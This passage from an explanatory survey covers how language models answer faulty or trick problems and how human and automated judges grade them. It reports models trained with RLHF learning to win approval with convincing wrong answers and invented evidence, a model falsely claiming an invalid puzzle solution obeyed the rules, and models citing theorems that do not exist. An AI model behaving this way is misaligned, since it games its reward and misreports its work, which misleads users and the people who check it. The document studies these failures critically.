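Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely moved.

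| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Judges' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise. A greater willingness to accept every answer doesn't fully explain it either. With the Arena reward, about half of the answers were right both before and after training, so J is roughly 1 minus twice the error rate. J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04, which means the readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. With the other reading reward, they made more mistakes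 than they would have by guessing at random.

The students put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But its faulty programs often passed all of those tests, and their more tangled logic and fewer helper functions made them harder to read. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. One reader approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

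### Objections and a failed replication

The readers had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which most adults would need about 15 minutes to read. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument, so these false acceptance rates are probably higher than careful readers would produce. The rates may still be realistic for users in a hurry.

A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passages. In most cases, then, the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, which left little except persuasive writing to reward.

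Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena reward, using full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, so the missing text mattered a great deal.

The original researchers defended the design in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique. They said that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable, but they should have mentioned it in their paper, since the paper presents the training as standard practice.

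The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces more convincing wrong answers, but the human measurements still stand, because readers did accept more of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part, so we don't know whether the 28% of answers that stayed wrong after their training became more convincing. Even if people accepted 70% of them, as in the original experiment, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. Before training, with 51% of answers wrong and 47% of those accepted, the figure would be about 24, so the gain in accuracy would outweigh the decline in people's judgment.

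The accident also made the experiment more relevant to faulty problems than its designers intended. During training, most questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The model had to answer anyway, and the judge that rewarded it couldn't see the missing information, so the model learned to argue well for guesses. But the human readers had the full passage, so the experiment doesn't measure how people judge questions with a missing premise.

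The programming result is less exposed to these objections. The experiment cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and its tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect. Nobody has settled the matter by rerunning the experiment without those limits. The experiment also had only ten judges, nine of whom did worse when judging the model after its training.

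### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers train reasoning models partly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The reward depends on matching the answer key or passing a full set of tests, so sounding convincing doesn't raise the score. Wen and colleagues also trained on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports the idea that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

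But checkable rewards usually cover only part of the training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a reasoning model, adds a stage of RLHF after the stages with checkable answers. The earlier stages had made the final replies longer without making them correspondingly more useful, and the RLHF stage was meant to make them concise, helpful and harmless. *Rufus-Air* describes the reward model's scores as noisy and notes that a higher score doesn't always mean a better reply. This stage can therefore again reward the model for pleasing a judge, although the developers also penalised length, one of the features that voters favour.

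A program that checks only the final answer also can't penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. If a problem is missing a premise but the answer key lists an answer anyway, that error distorts training as well as grading. If a model's guesses match the key one time in ten, guessing earns an average reward of 0.1 and pointing out the flaw earns nothing. Training will favour guessing, even with no human judge involved, unless the developer deliberately includes faulty problems and rewards the model for finding the fault.

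## How models answer faulty and trick problems, and how tests score them

Training that rewards only agreement with an answer key favours guessing, and in tests on faulty problems, models often guess even after noticing the fault. These tests measured how often models fail, but none checked whether people found the failures convincing. Most of the 2025 scores are for models that developers have since replaced. The tests also contain scoring errors, with some failures counted as successes and some successes counted as failures.

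### Problems with a missing premise

In one problem that Fan and colleagues used, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, or 540 metres in all. Without the length of a sprint, a reader can work out only that he runs nine sprints a week. The researchers removed one number from each of 582 problems of this kind, checked by hand that the remaining information no longer gave an answer, and compared the models' replies to the complete and incomplete versions. GPT-4o graded the replies, counting one as a success if it identified the gap and then declined to answer or asked for the missing fact.

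| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Identified the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The first two models in the table are ordinary models, and the other three are reasoning models. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and for o3-mini and R1 the extra text didn't help. But o1 identified the gap more often than any of the other four, so training a model to reason doesn't have to make it worse at identifying such gaps.

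R1 identified the fault in 84% of the mismatched problems, such as the one about Paco's cookies and pencils, but in only 4% of the competition problems with a premise removed. A human judge would probably catch the obvious faults too.

In 95.5% of cases, R1's reasoning trace expressed doubt about whether the problem could be solved, typically by the second step, so its low score doesn't mean it overlooked the gap. In about four replies out of five, R1 wrote down the doubt but didn't act on it. Some of those replies may have stated an assumption and answered under it, which isn't always a failure. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but don't express it.

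Judges who see only the final answer miss the doubt a model expresses in its reasoning trace. That doubt could warn those who read the whole trace, because R1 wrote "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per reply when a number was missing and about four times when the problem was complete. Unusual length is another warning sign. Both signs would be less useful in a product that shows only a summary of the reasoning.

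Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern across a much wider range of questions. Their test has more than 35,000, including one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions that the models should have declined to answer, the reasoning versions declined 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its performance on the unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse.

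The study also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage, to find where in training the damage happens. Abstention generally improved when the models learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers. It fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply at the first stage, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions. These results support the idea that checkable rewards encourage guessing, but they don't support blaming preference training for all of the damage.

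The size of the effect is less certain. The automated grader agreed with people only 88% of the time, and the researchers cut off the reasoning after 4,000 tokens, a limit some models could easily reach by repeating themselves. A system prompt that described when not to answer raised abstention in both kinds of model, so at least part of the problem is that models don't treat declining as permitted by default.

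### Famous puzzles made easy

Trick problems test whether a model answers the question as written or a similar one it has memorized. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious.

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colours must both reach zero, so the difference between those two must start as a multiple of three. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.

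The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so it can be solved without any theory. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon.

o1 correctly answered yes to the edited puzzle, but it got there using the machinery from the original. It calculated a quantity that no meeting can change, found that an all-maroon island was consistent with it, and concluded that the chameleons could get there. That only shows that the usual obstacle is absent. It never mentioned pairing purple with yellow. A test that checks final answers counts this as a success, as would most judges.

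Every model scored lower on the easy versions than on the original puzzles. o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. These figures come from the paper's table of results, and its text describes somewhat smaller gaps. On 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the one for the original. This mistake is especially convincing because a judge who half-remembers the original puzzle would recognise every step.

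To test whether memory of the original puzzles was to blame, Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models did better on the rewritten versions, so memory was part of the problem, but not all of it. o1 scored 77% on the originals, 50% on the easy versions and only 59% on the rewritten ones. That last score is strangely low if the answers were as obvious as the researchers intended, so some of the puzzles may have been less clear than they thought. o3's scores on the same three sets were 73%, 75% and 80%, which show no drop.

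### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a one-line question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the nearest car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? This is a trick problem because it looks like an ordinary question about a short trip, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question ten times. Only five models gave the correct answer, "drive", every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 never did. Across all 53 models, 106 of 530 answers were correct, or 20%.

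A survey company asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose "drive". People did better than 46 of the models, but more than a quarter of them still got it wrong. Someone who would have answered "walk" has little reason to reject that answer from a model, particularly if it comes with a sensible paragraph about fuel and exercise.

Some correct answers came with bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

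#### Testing whether the reason matters

A model could also say "drive" just because driving seems the safer recommendation. To tell these cases apart, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of questions. In one version of each question, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option, and in the other, a small edit removes that requirement. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only pairs where people clearly preferred opposite answers to the two versions.

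They measured how often a model chose the more demanding option when it was necessary, then subtracted how often the model chose it when it was unnecessary. This is Youden's J again, applied to the model's choices instead of a judge's verdicts.

| | Chose it when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
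| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth of the ten models across both kinds of question, but a test with only the first kind would have put it at the top with a perfect score. The figures for people slightly overstate their performance, because the questions were selected using the same people's answers.

Models still did worst on questions like the original, where an object has to be at the destination. They got 73% of these right, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. When a question asked about walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

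An experiment with seven open-weight models suggests why. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model favoured walking. Six models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Distance would have made no difference if they had treated the car as a requirement, but they treated it as one consideration among others. The seventh correctly favoured driving at every distance, but partly because of a general bias towards driving. Its preference also grew with distance, and it only mildly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

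### Impossible requests

The 2026 models that did well on those pairs did much worse on a test designed to be as hard as possible. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as using a lighter 50 metres underwater or carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. To succeed, a model had to point out that the request was impossible and not supply a plan that ignored this.

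| Model | Pointed it out and declined | Noticed but went along | Total | Never raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 68.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 67.2% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 66.3% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 39.9% | 59.7% |

The best of the 12 models succeeded only 54.8% of the time, but that score is a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use. The researchers tried each request on a strong reasoning model, kept the ones it failed, and rewrote the others until the catch was harder to spot. A test built this way can compare models, though it may be unfair to those most like the model used to build it.

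The ranking also depends on what counts as success. If a model has to decline, Claude Opus 4.7 is well ahead. If noticing the impossibility is enough, the top four models are within five points, with GLM-5.1 slightly ahead. Which standard is better depends on where the warning appears. A reply that opens with "this can't work underwater" and then explains what would work on land is useful, but one that mentions the problem in the last line of a detailed plan probably isn't, because a judge may already have accepted the plan.

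Wu and colleagues also asked models about the relevant fact separately, without the misleading task, and they often answered correctly. This matches what Fan and colleagues found a year earlier with missing premises. In both cases, the models have the knowledge but don't use it when the wording of a task prompts them to answer.

### When the scoring is wrong

Whether these failures show up in a score depends on which questions a test includes and how it marks them. In an earlier 500-question test by Li and colleagues, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions first raised the share of questions it got right every time from 51.2% to 57.8%. The whole gain came from questions where a hidden requirement had been removed. On questions that still had one, which the instruction was meant to help with, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

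An automated grader can misgrade almost every answer to one kind of question. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers to their paired questions. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, the grader made no mistakes. When the instructions also described the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on the versions where that requirement no longer applied, because it applied the requirement from the other version in the pair. It still made no mistakes on all the other versions, so checking it only on those would not have revealed the problem.

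#### Agreement with a wrong answer key

Errors in the answer key can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a share w of the questions have the wrong answer in the key. Let a be the model's accuracy on the other questions, and g the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Then

measured score = (1 − w)a + wg.

A model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − w, where w is the fraction of the answer key that is wrong. If 10% of the key is wrong, that model scores 90%, and any model that scores higher must have given some of the key's wrong answers.

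In an invented example, the answer key is again wrong on 10% of the questions. Model A gets 95% of the sound questions right and never repeats the key's mistakes, so it scores 85.5%. Model B gets only 92% of the sound questions right but repeats 60% of the mistakes, so it scores 88.8% despite being less accurate. Model B might have seen the test during training, or it might make the same tempting error as whoever wrote the key.

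Checkers usually look for errors in a test's answer key by re-examining the questions that strong models "failed". This finds good answers that the key marks wrong, but it misses the questions that inflate the score, where the model and the key give the same wrong answer. To find those, checkers have to re-solve some of the questions that the model apparently got right.

### The unsolvable river crossings

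The best-known scoring error in this area made models look worse rather than better. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models steadily larger versions of four kinds of puzzle. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. The researchers took this as a sign of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning, and the paper attracted a lot of attention.

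In one of the puzzles, several actors, each with one agent, have to cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat can't cross empty, and it holds two people in puzzles with two or three pairs and three people in larger ones. Six or more pairs can't all get across with a three-person boat, yet the original experiments included such cases and scored the models as failing them.

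It takes only a few steps to see why six pairs are too many:

1. Once there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent. Otherwise they would be with someone else's.
2. From then on, each bank holds complete pairs, so the boat has to carry complete pairs as well. A three-person boat has room for only one. If one pair crosses and one pair brings the boat back, nothing has changed.
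3. The first agents to cross do so in a single trip, so there are at most three of them. One pair then has to return with the boat, which leaves at most two agents on the far bank.
4. The only way out is for all the remaining agents to cross together, and at most three can.

That makes five agents. When k is 2 or 3, a boat that holds k people can get at most 2k − 1 pairs across, a limit that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) cites. A four-person boat can take two pairs over and bring one back, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far side, and any number can cross.

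#### The rebuttal and Apple's reply

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credited to Lawsen and the model Claude Opus, pointed out the impossible crossings within days. It also objected that another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, required lists of moves so long that models risked running out of space. According to Malek and colleagues, the rebuttal began as a joke, but some of the flaws it described were real.

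The complaint about the river crossings is plainly correct. The prompt said that the solution "must be a list of boat moves", so a model that worked out that no such list existed could not pass. The false rejection rate on those puzzles was therefore 100%.

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the crossings with six or more pairs. In their reply, they acknowledge indirectly that these puzzles had no solution, writing that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size and that a four-person boat would be needed. They maintain that their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

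#### What is left of the original claim

Models do fail on small crossings. In one trace printed in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries to move two pairs. It sends actor 1 and agent 1 across, brings agent 1 back, and then sends actor 2 and agent 2. That leaves actor 1 on the far bank with agent 2 and without agent 1, which breaks the rule. The output nevertheless includes "Perfect!" and a claim that nobody ever broke the rule. The instructions had included a correct solution for two pairs as an example of the format. Such answers are fiddly for people to check too, and the paper's note on this mistake names the wrong bank.

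It is less clear what such failures show about reasoning in general. Chan (2025) complained in *Beware General Claims about “Generalizable Reasoning Capabilities”* that the Apple paper passed over mundane explanations. One is that small errors add up in the Tower of Hanoi. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and a single illegal move fails the whole attempt. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) about 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) about 8% of the time. The drop would look like a collapse even though the model's accuracy on each move is the same in both puzzles.

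The paper has a reasonable answer to the complaint about space. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the space they had, and in the eight-disk puzzle they typically made their first mistake after only about 40 moves. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, which suggests they had more trouble carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake than finding a method.

An accumulation of small errors can't explain why models fail the river-crossing puzzle, because a model that gets 99% of moves right would complete all 11 moves about 90% of the time. But the number of moves is a poor guide to the puzzle's difficulty. Three pairs are the most that a two-person boat can carry across, so there is very little room for a wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may also have seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

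The corrected results show that several reasoning models from early 2025, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were unreliable at a small, solvable planning puzzle. The six-pair crossings add no evidence for this. They could have been useful if the researchers had included them on purpose, told the models that some puzzles might have no solution, and given credit for identifying those puzzles.

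## Expert grading of mathematical proofs

Research problems have no answer key, so an expert has to read a model's proof and decide whether it is valid and whether it answers the question its poser meant to ask. In a Google DeepMind study of problems posed by Paul Erdős, mathematicians recorded these two verdicts separately. This study is the closest evidence so far on how experts judge answers to faulty problems.

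### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Since 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected Erdős's problems on a website, which listed 1,179 of them at the time of the study. The site's label "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and found none, so a problem labeled open may already have been solved.

For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's built-in checker, which reads its proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. A team of mostly non-specialists quickly narrowed these to 27. Specialists then examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts when they weren't sure whether a correct answer was new. The mathematicians reached a definite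 verdict on 200 of the 212 answers.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Valid for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The other 12 were ambiguous, some because the question itself was open-ended. Of the 13 successes, nine turned out to have solutions in the literature and four appeared to be new.

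The checker's false trust was 68.5% if any valid proof counts as a success, and 93.5% if the proof must also answer the intended question. Automated graders often accept bad reasoning when the final answer is right, but a misreading is even harder to catch if the checker sees only the wording the solver saw. The study doesn't report the checker's false acceptance rate because nobody graded the 488 problems on which no answer passed.

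These figures describe one agent during one week in 2025, and AI has since proved major theorems. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The 13 successes therefore don't show what AI can prove now. The gap between 63 valid proofs and 13 useful ones still matters, because a stronger model can also prove the wrong statement.

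### Where the misreadings came from

Most of the misreadings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning, such as "convolution." In additive convolution, the nth term is found by multiplying terms of two sequences whose positions add up to n, then summing the products. In Dirichlet convolution, the positions must multiply to n instead. For n = 6, the first includes the pair 2 and 4, while the second includes 2 and 3. A problem can be much easier under one meaning than under the other.

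Bloom's website states its conventions, but the researchers had not given them to Aletheia. Many of the 50 misreadings are therefore partly the fault of the prompt. Ordinary users can cause similar misreadings when they leave out a fact that seems too obvious to mention.

Other misreadings came from copying errors or omissions on the website, and a few from slips in Erdős's own papers. These mistakes usually made a problem too easy, so a very short solution to an old problem is a reason to reread the question, though misread problems don't always have very short solutions.

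#### Problem 75

Problem 75 is about graphs, which consist of points (called vertices) and lines joining some pairs of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no two joined by a line have the same colour. An independent set is a group of vertices with no lines between them.

As stated on the website, the problem was whether some graph has chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though its finite parts contain very large independent sets. For every ε > 0 and all large enough n, any n of its vertices had to include an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices.

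Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020:

1. By the theorem, there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite part that needs k colours, for k of at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) vertices.
2. Any n vertices therefore need at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours. For a billion vertices, seven colours are enough.
3. Vertices of the same colour form an independent set. With seven colours, the most common one covers at least a seventh of the billion vertices, or about 143 million.
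4. In general, the independent set has at least n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3) vertices. This exceeds n^(1−ε) for large n, because n^ε grows much faster than log₂(log₂ n).

The proof is valid, and the website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But in that paper Erdős had left out the condition that the graph has only ℵ₁ vertices, although he stated the problem correctly in two other papers. Feng and colleagues learned of the omission from outside experts after confirming that the proof was correct.

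The missing condition matters. Another of Google's models solved a stronger version of the problem, in which the independent set has to contain a fixed fraction of the n vertices. After the researchers repaired one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, the solution guaranteed an independent set containing a quarter of the n vertices. But its graph has more than ℵ₁ vertices, and one can't just discard the extra ones. By an argument in the solution, any ℵ₁ of the vertices need only countably many colours, so the smaller graph would no longer have chromatic number ℵ₁.

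Neither proof contained anything that would have alerted a judge to the missing condition. Comparing the website with its source wouldn't have revealed it either, because the source contained the same mistake.

#### The cost of finding a misreading

The study shows how much work it took the experts to find these misreadings. Since they did find them, the study doesn't show that misreadings usually fool experts. It also can't show how often experts miss them, because nobody planted misreadings or had a second team grade the same answers.

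Feng and colleagues spent the longest on the last and hardest step, checking whether each solution was already published and whether it addressed the intended problem. They don't say how much time each check took. During this step, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four, and the number of meaningful successes also fell. Some of the decreases came only after outside experts or the public had seen the solutions. The researchers attribute them to earlier literature rather than to mathematical errors.

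The team found the misreadings only because it kept examining answers that had already passed, as in an audit of an answer key. Someone who asks a model a single question is unlikely to recheck an answer this way and usually has no specialists to consult.

### Agreeing on the question after seeing an answer

Experts settled on the intended question in Problem 728 only after a model had solved a different version. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where a, b and n are whole numbers and n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.

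Without further conditions, this is trivial. If b = n, then a! n! divides n! a!, and the gap is a, which can be as large as one likes. Erdős presumably had something harder in mind, but the wording on the website left his meaning unclear.

According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026, based on an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Harmonic's system Aristotle had written it in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Participants in the website's forum discussed what Erdős had meant and agreed to call the result partial. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to the version of the problem they had settled on, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that version.

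The final theorem requires both a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for a constant ε between 0 and 1/2, which rules out b = n. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, it gives infinitely many examples in which the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

"Partial" was a sensible verdict because it recognised a valid proof without treating the question as closed. But Erdős died in 1996 and could not be asked what he meant, so the "intended" reading was the one that informed people agreed on. Choosing that reading after seeing a solution could be unfair to the solver, although this solver met the new standard within two days.

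### How far expert graders agree

Experts can also disagree about a proof when they agree on the question. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to Problem 1051, which Feng and colleagues consider the most interesting problem it solved. The proof's only justification for an important step was "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four graders accepted the proof because they thought the step was standard enough to leave out, while the fifth rejected it as not rigorous enough. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the researchers published a solution from another run.

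Such disagreements are less common when graders only have to mark a proof right or wrong. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 90.4% for competition proofs. The figure appears to come from the Open Proof Corpus, a 2025 collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts. If two graders make mistakes independently and equally often, 90.4% agreement means each is wrong about 5% of the time. But two graders who overlook the same gap also agree, so their error rate could be higher.

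Experts agree less often on finer scales. Ospanov and colleagues took solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, planted errors in them, and had two experts mark 48 of the altered solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the automated graders matched the experts' marks as closely as the experts matched each other.

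Experts had already graded complete solutions by leading reasoning models shortly after the same olympiad, for *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). Such models were already doing well in contests that check only the final answer, but here the best scored about 25% and the others less than 5%, which shows why someone needs to read the whole proof. These scores were outdated by July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

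### From open discussion to blind refereeing

Google's researchers were grading their own company's system. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses problems from unpublished research that its contributors have already proved. Misreadings are less likely because the person who wrote the question can say what it meant.

#### The first batch

The organisers released the first ten problems in February 2026 and gave anyone a week to try them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this round as an informal experiment. Participants ran their own systems, nobody checked whether humans had helped, and an online discussion replaced official grading. According to Liu, expert reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

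Aletheia produced two answers to the seventh problem. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), one was valid, but the other, though polished, had a fatal and well-hidden error. The flawed answer contained two proofs, which might have reassured a reader, but the second depended on the first.

This problem also relied on an unstated convention. Specialists assume the groups in question are "linear", though not all such groups are. An automated checker without this information could reject a proof for making the same assumption. It could therefore reject the flawed answer without finding the actual flaw. To prevent this, the researchers stated the assumption in the flawed answer before testing their checker on it.

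#### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models repeatedly and combine or check their work. About 30 experts graded the solutions, mostly during a two-day meeting in June 2026. Two or three referees read each solution, with random animal names concealing which system had written it.

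Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A mathematical error required only minor revisions if referees judged that a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not rank below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations.

Editors used the referees' reports to reach a single decision on each solution. In the table, "passed" means the solution was essentially flawless or needed minor revisions.

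| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, including five that were essentially flawless. ProofCouncil has only nine solutions because a technical fault prevented it from answering one problem. Technical errors also disrupted Momus, so its score may understate its ability.

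Some of the rejected solutions could easily have convinced a less expert judge. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. On another problem, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a set of total size zero. The rest of the proof needed the result to hold everywhere, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake.

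The referees also caught answers to the wrong question. The UCLA system proved a weaker theorem than the one the geometry problem required. Momus made up a definition of the central concept in a problem about operator algebras, and supported it with a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting.

The experts often complained that solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments". Non-expert judges are worst at noticing this kind of omission. The experts noticed many of them, presumably because they knew which steps were difficult.

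#### Borderline verdicts

Some grading decisions were unclear even to experts. ProofCouncil's solution to one problem relied on a supposedly known fact that appears nowhere in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time considering how to prove it. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it.

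Another problem was open-ended. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. For which p is there always a probability of at least p that the coins showing heads have a total weight of at least p? The mathematicians who set the problem had proved this only for p up to 10^−46, though they suspected it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil didn't find their result, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/k for whole numbers k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the solution passed, but it would have failed if graded against an answer key containing only the mathematicians' result.

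Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, calls the passing threshold "somewhat murky" and gives scores as ranges, six or seven for ProofCouncil and four or five for ChatGPT.

Blind grading stopped referees from favouring a particular company, but they still knew that AI had written every solution, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. The experiment also didn't measure how often the referees were wrong. The organisers didn't include any proofs with known errors, and nobody has reported a second round of refereeing to check the 17 passes.

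#### Too many proofs to referee

Grading 39 solutions took about 30 experts, and companies can now produce proofs much faster than experts can grade them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified at the time, according to Liu. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14. More manuscripts may contain mistakes, since readers can't have examined all 722 closely in that time.

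Automated checkers can help. Liu reports that a checker called OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose these examples to illustrate it, so they don't show how often it succeeds.

### What computer checking settles

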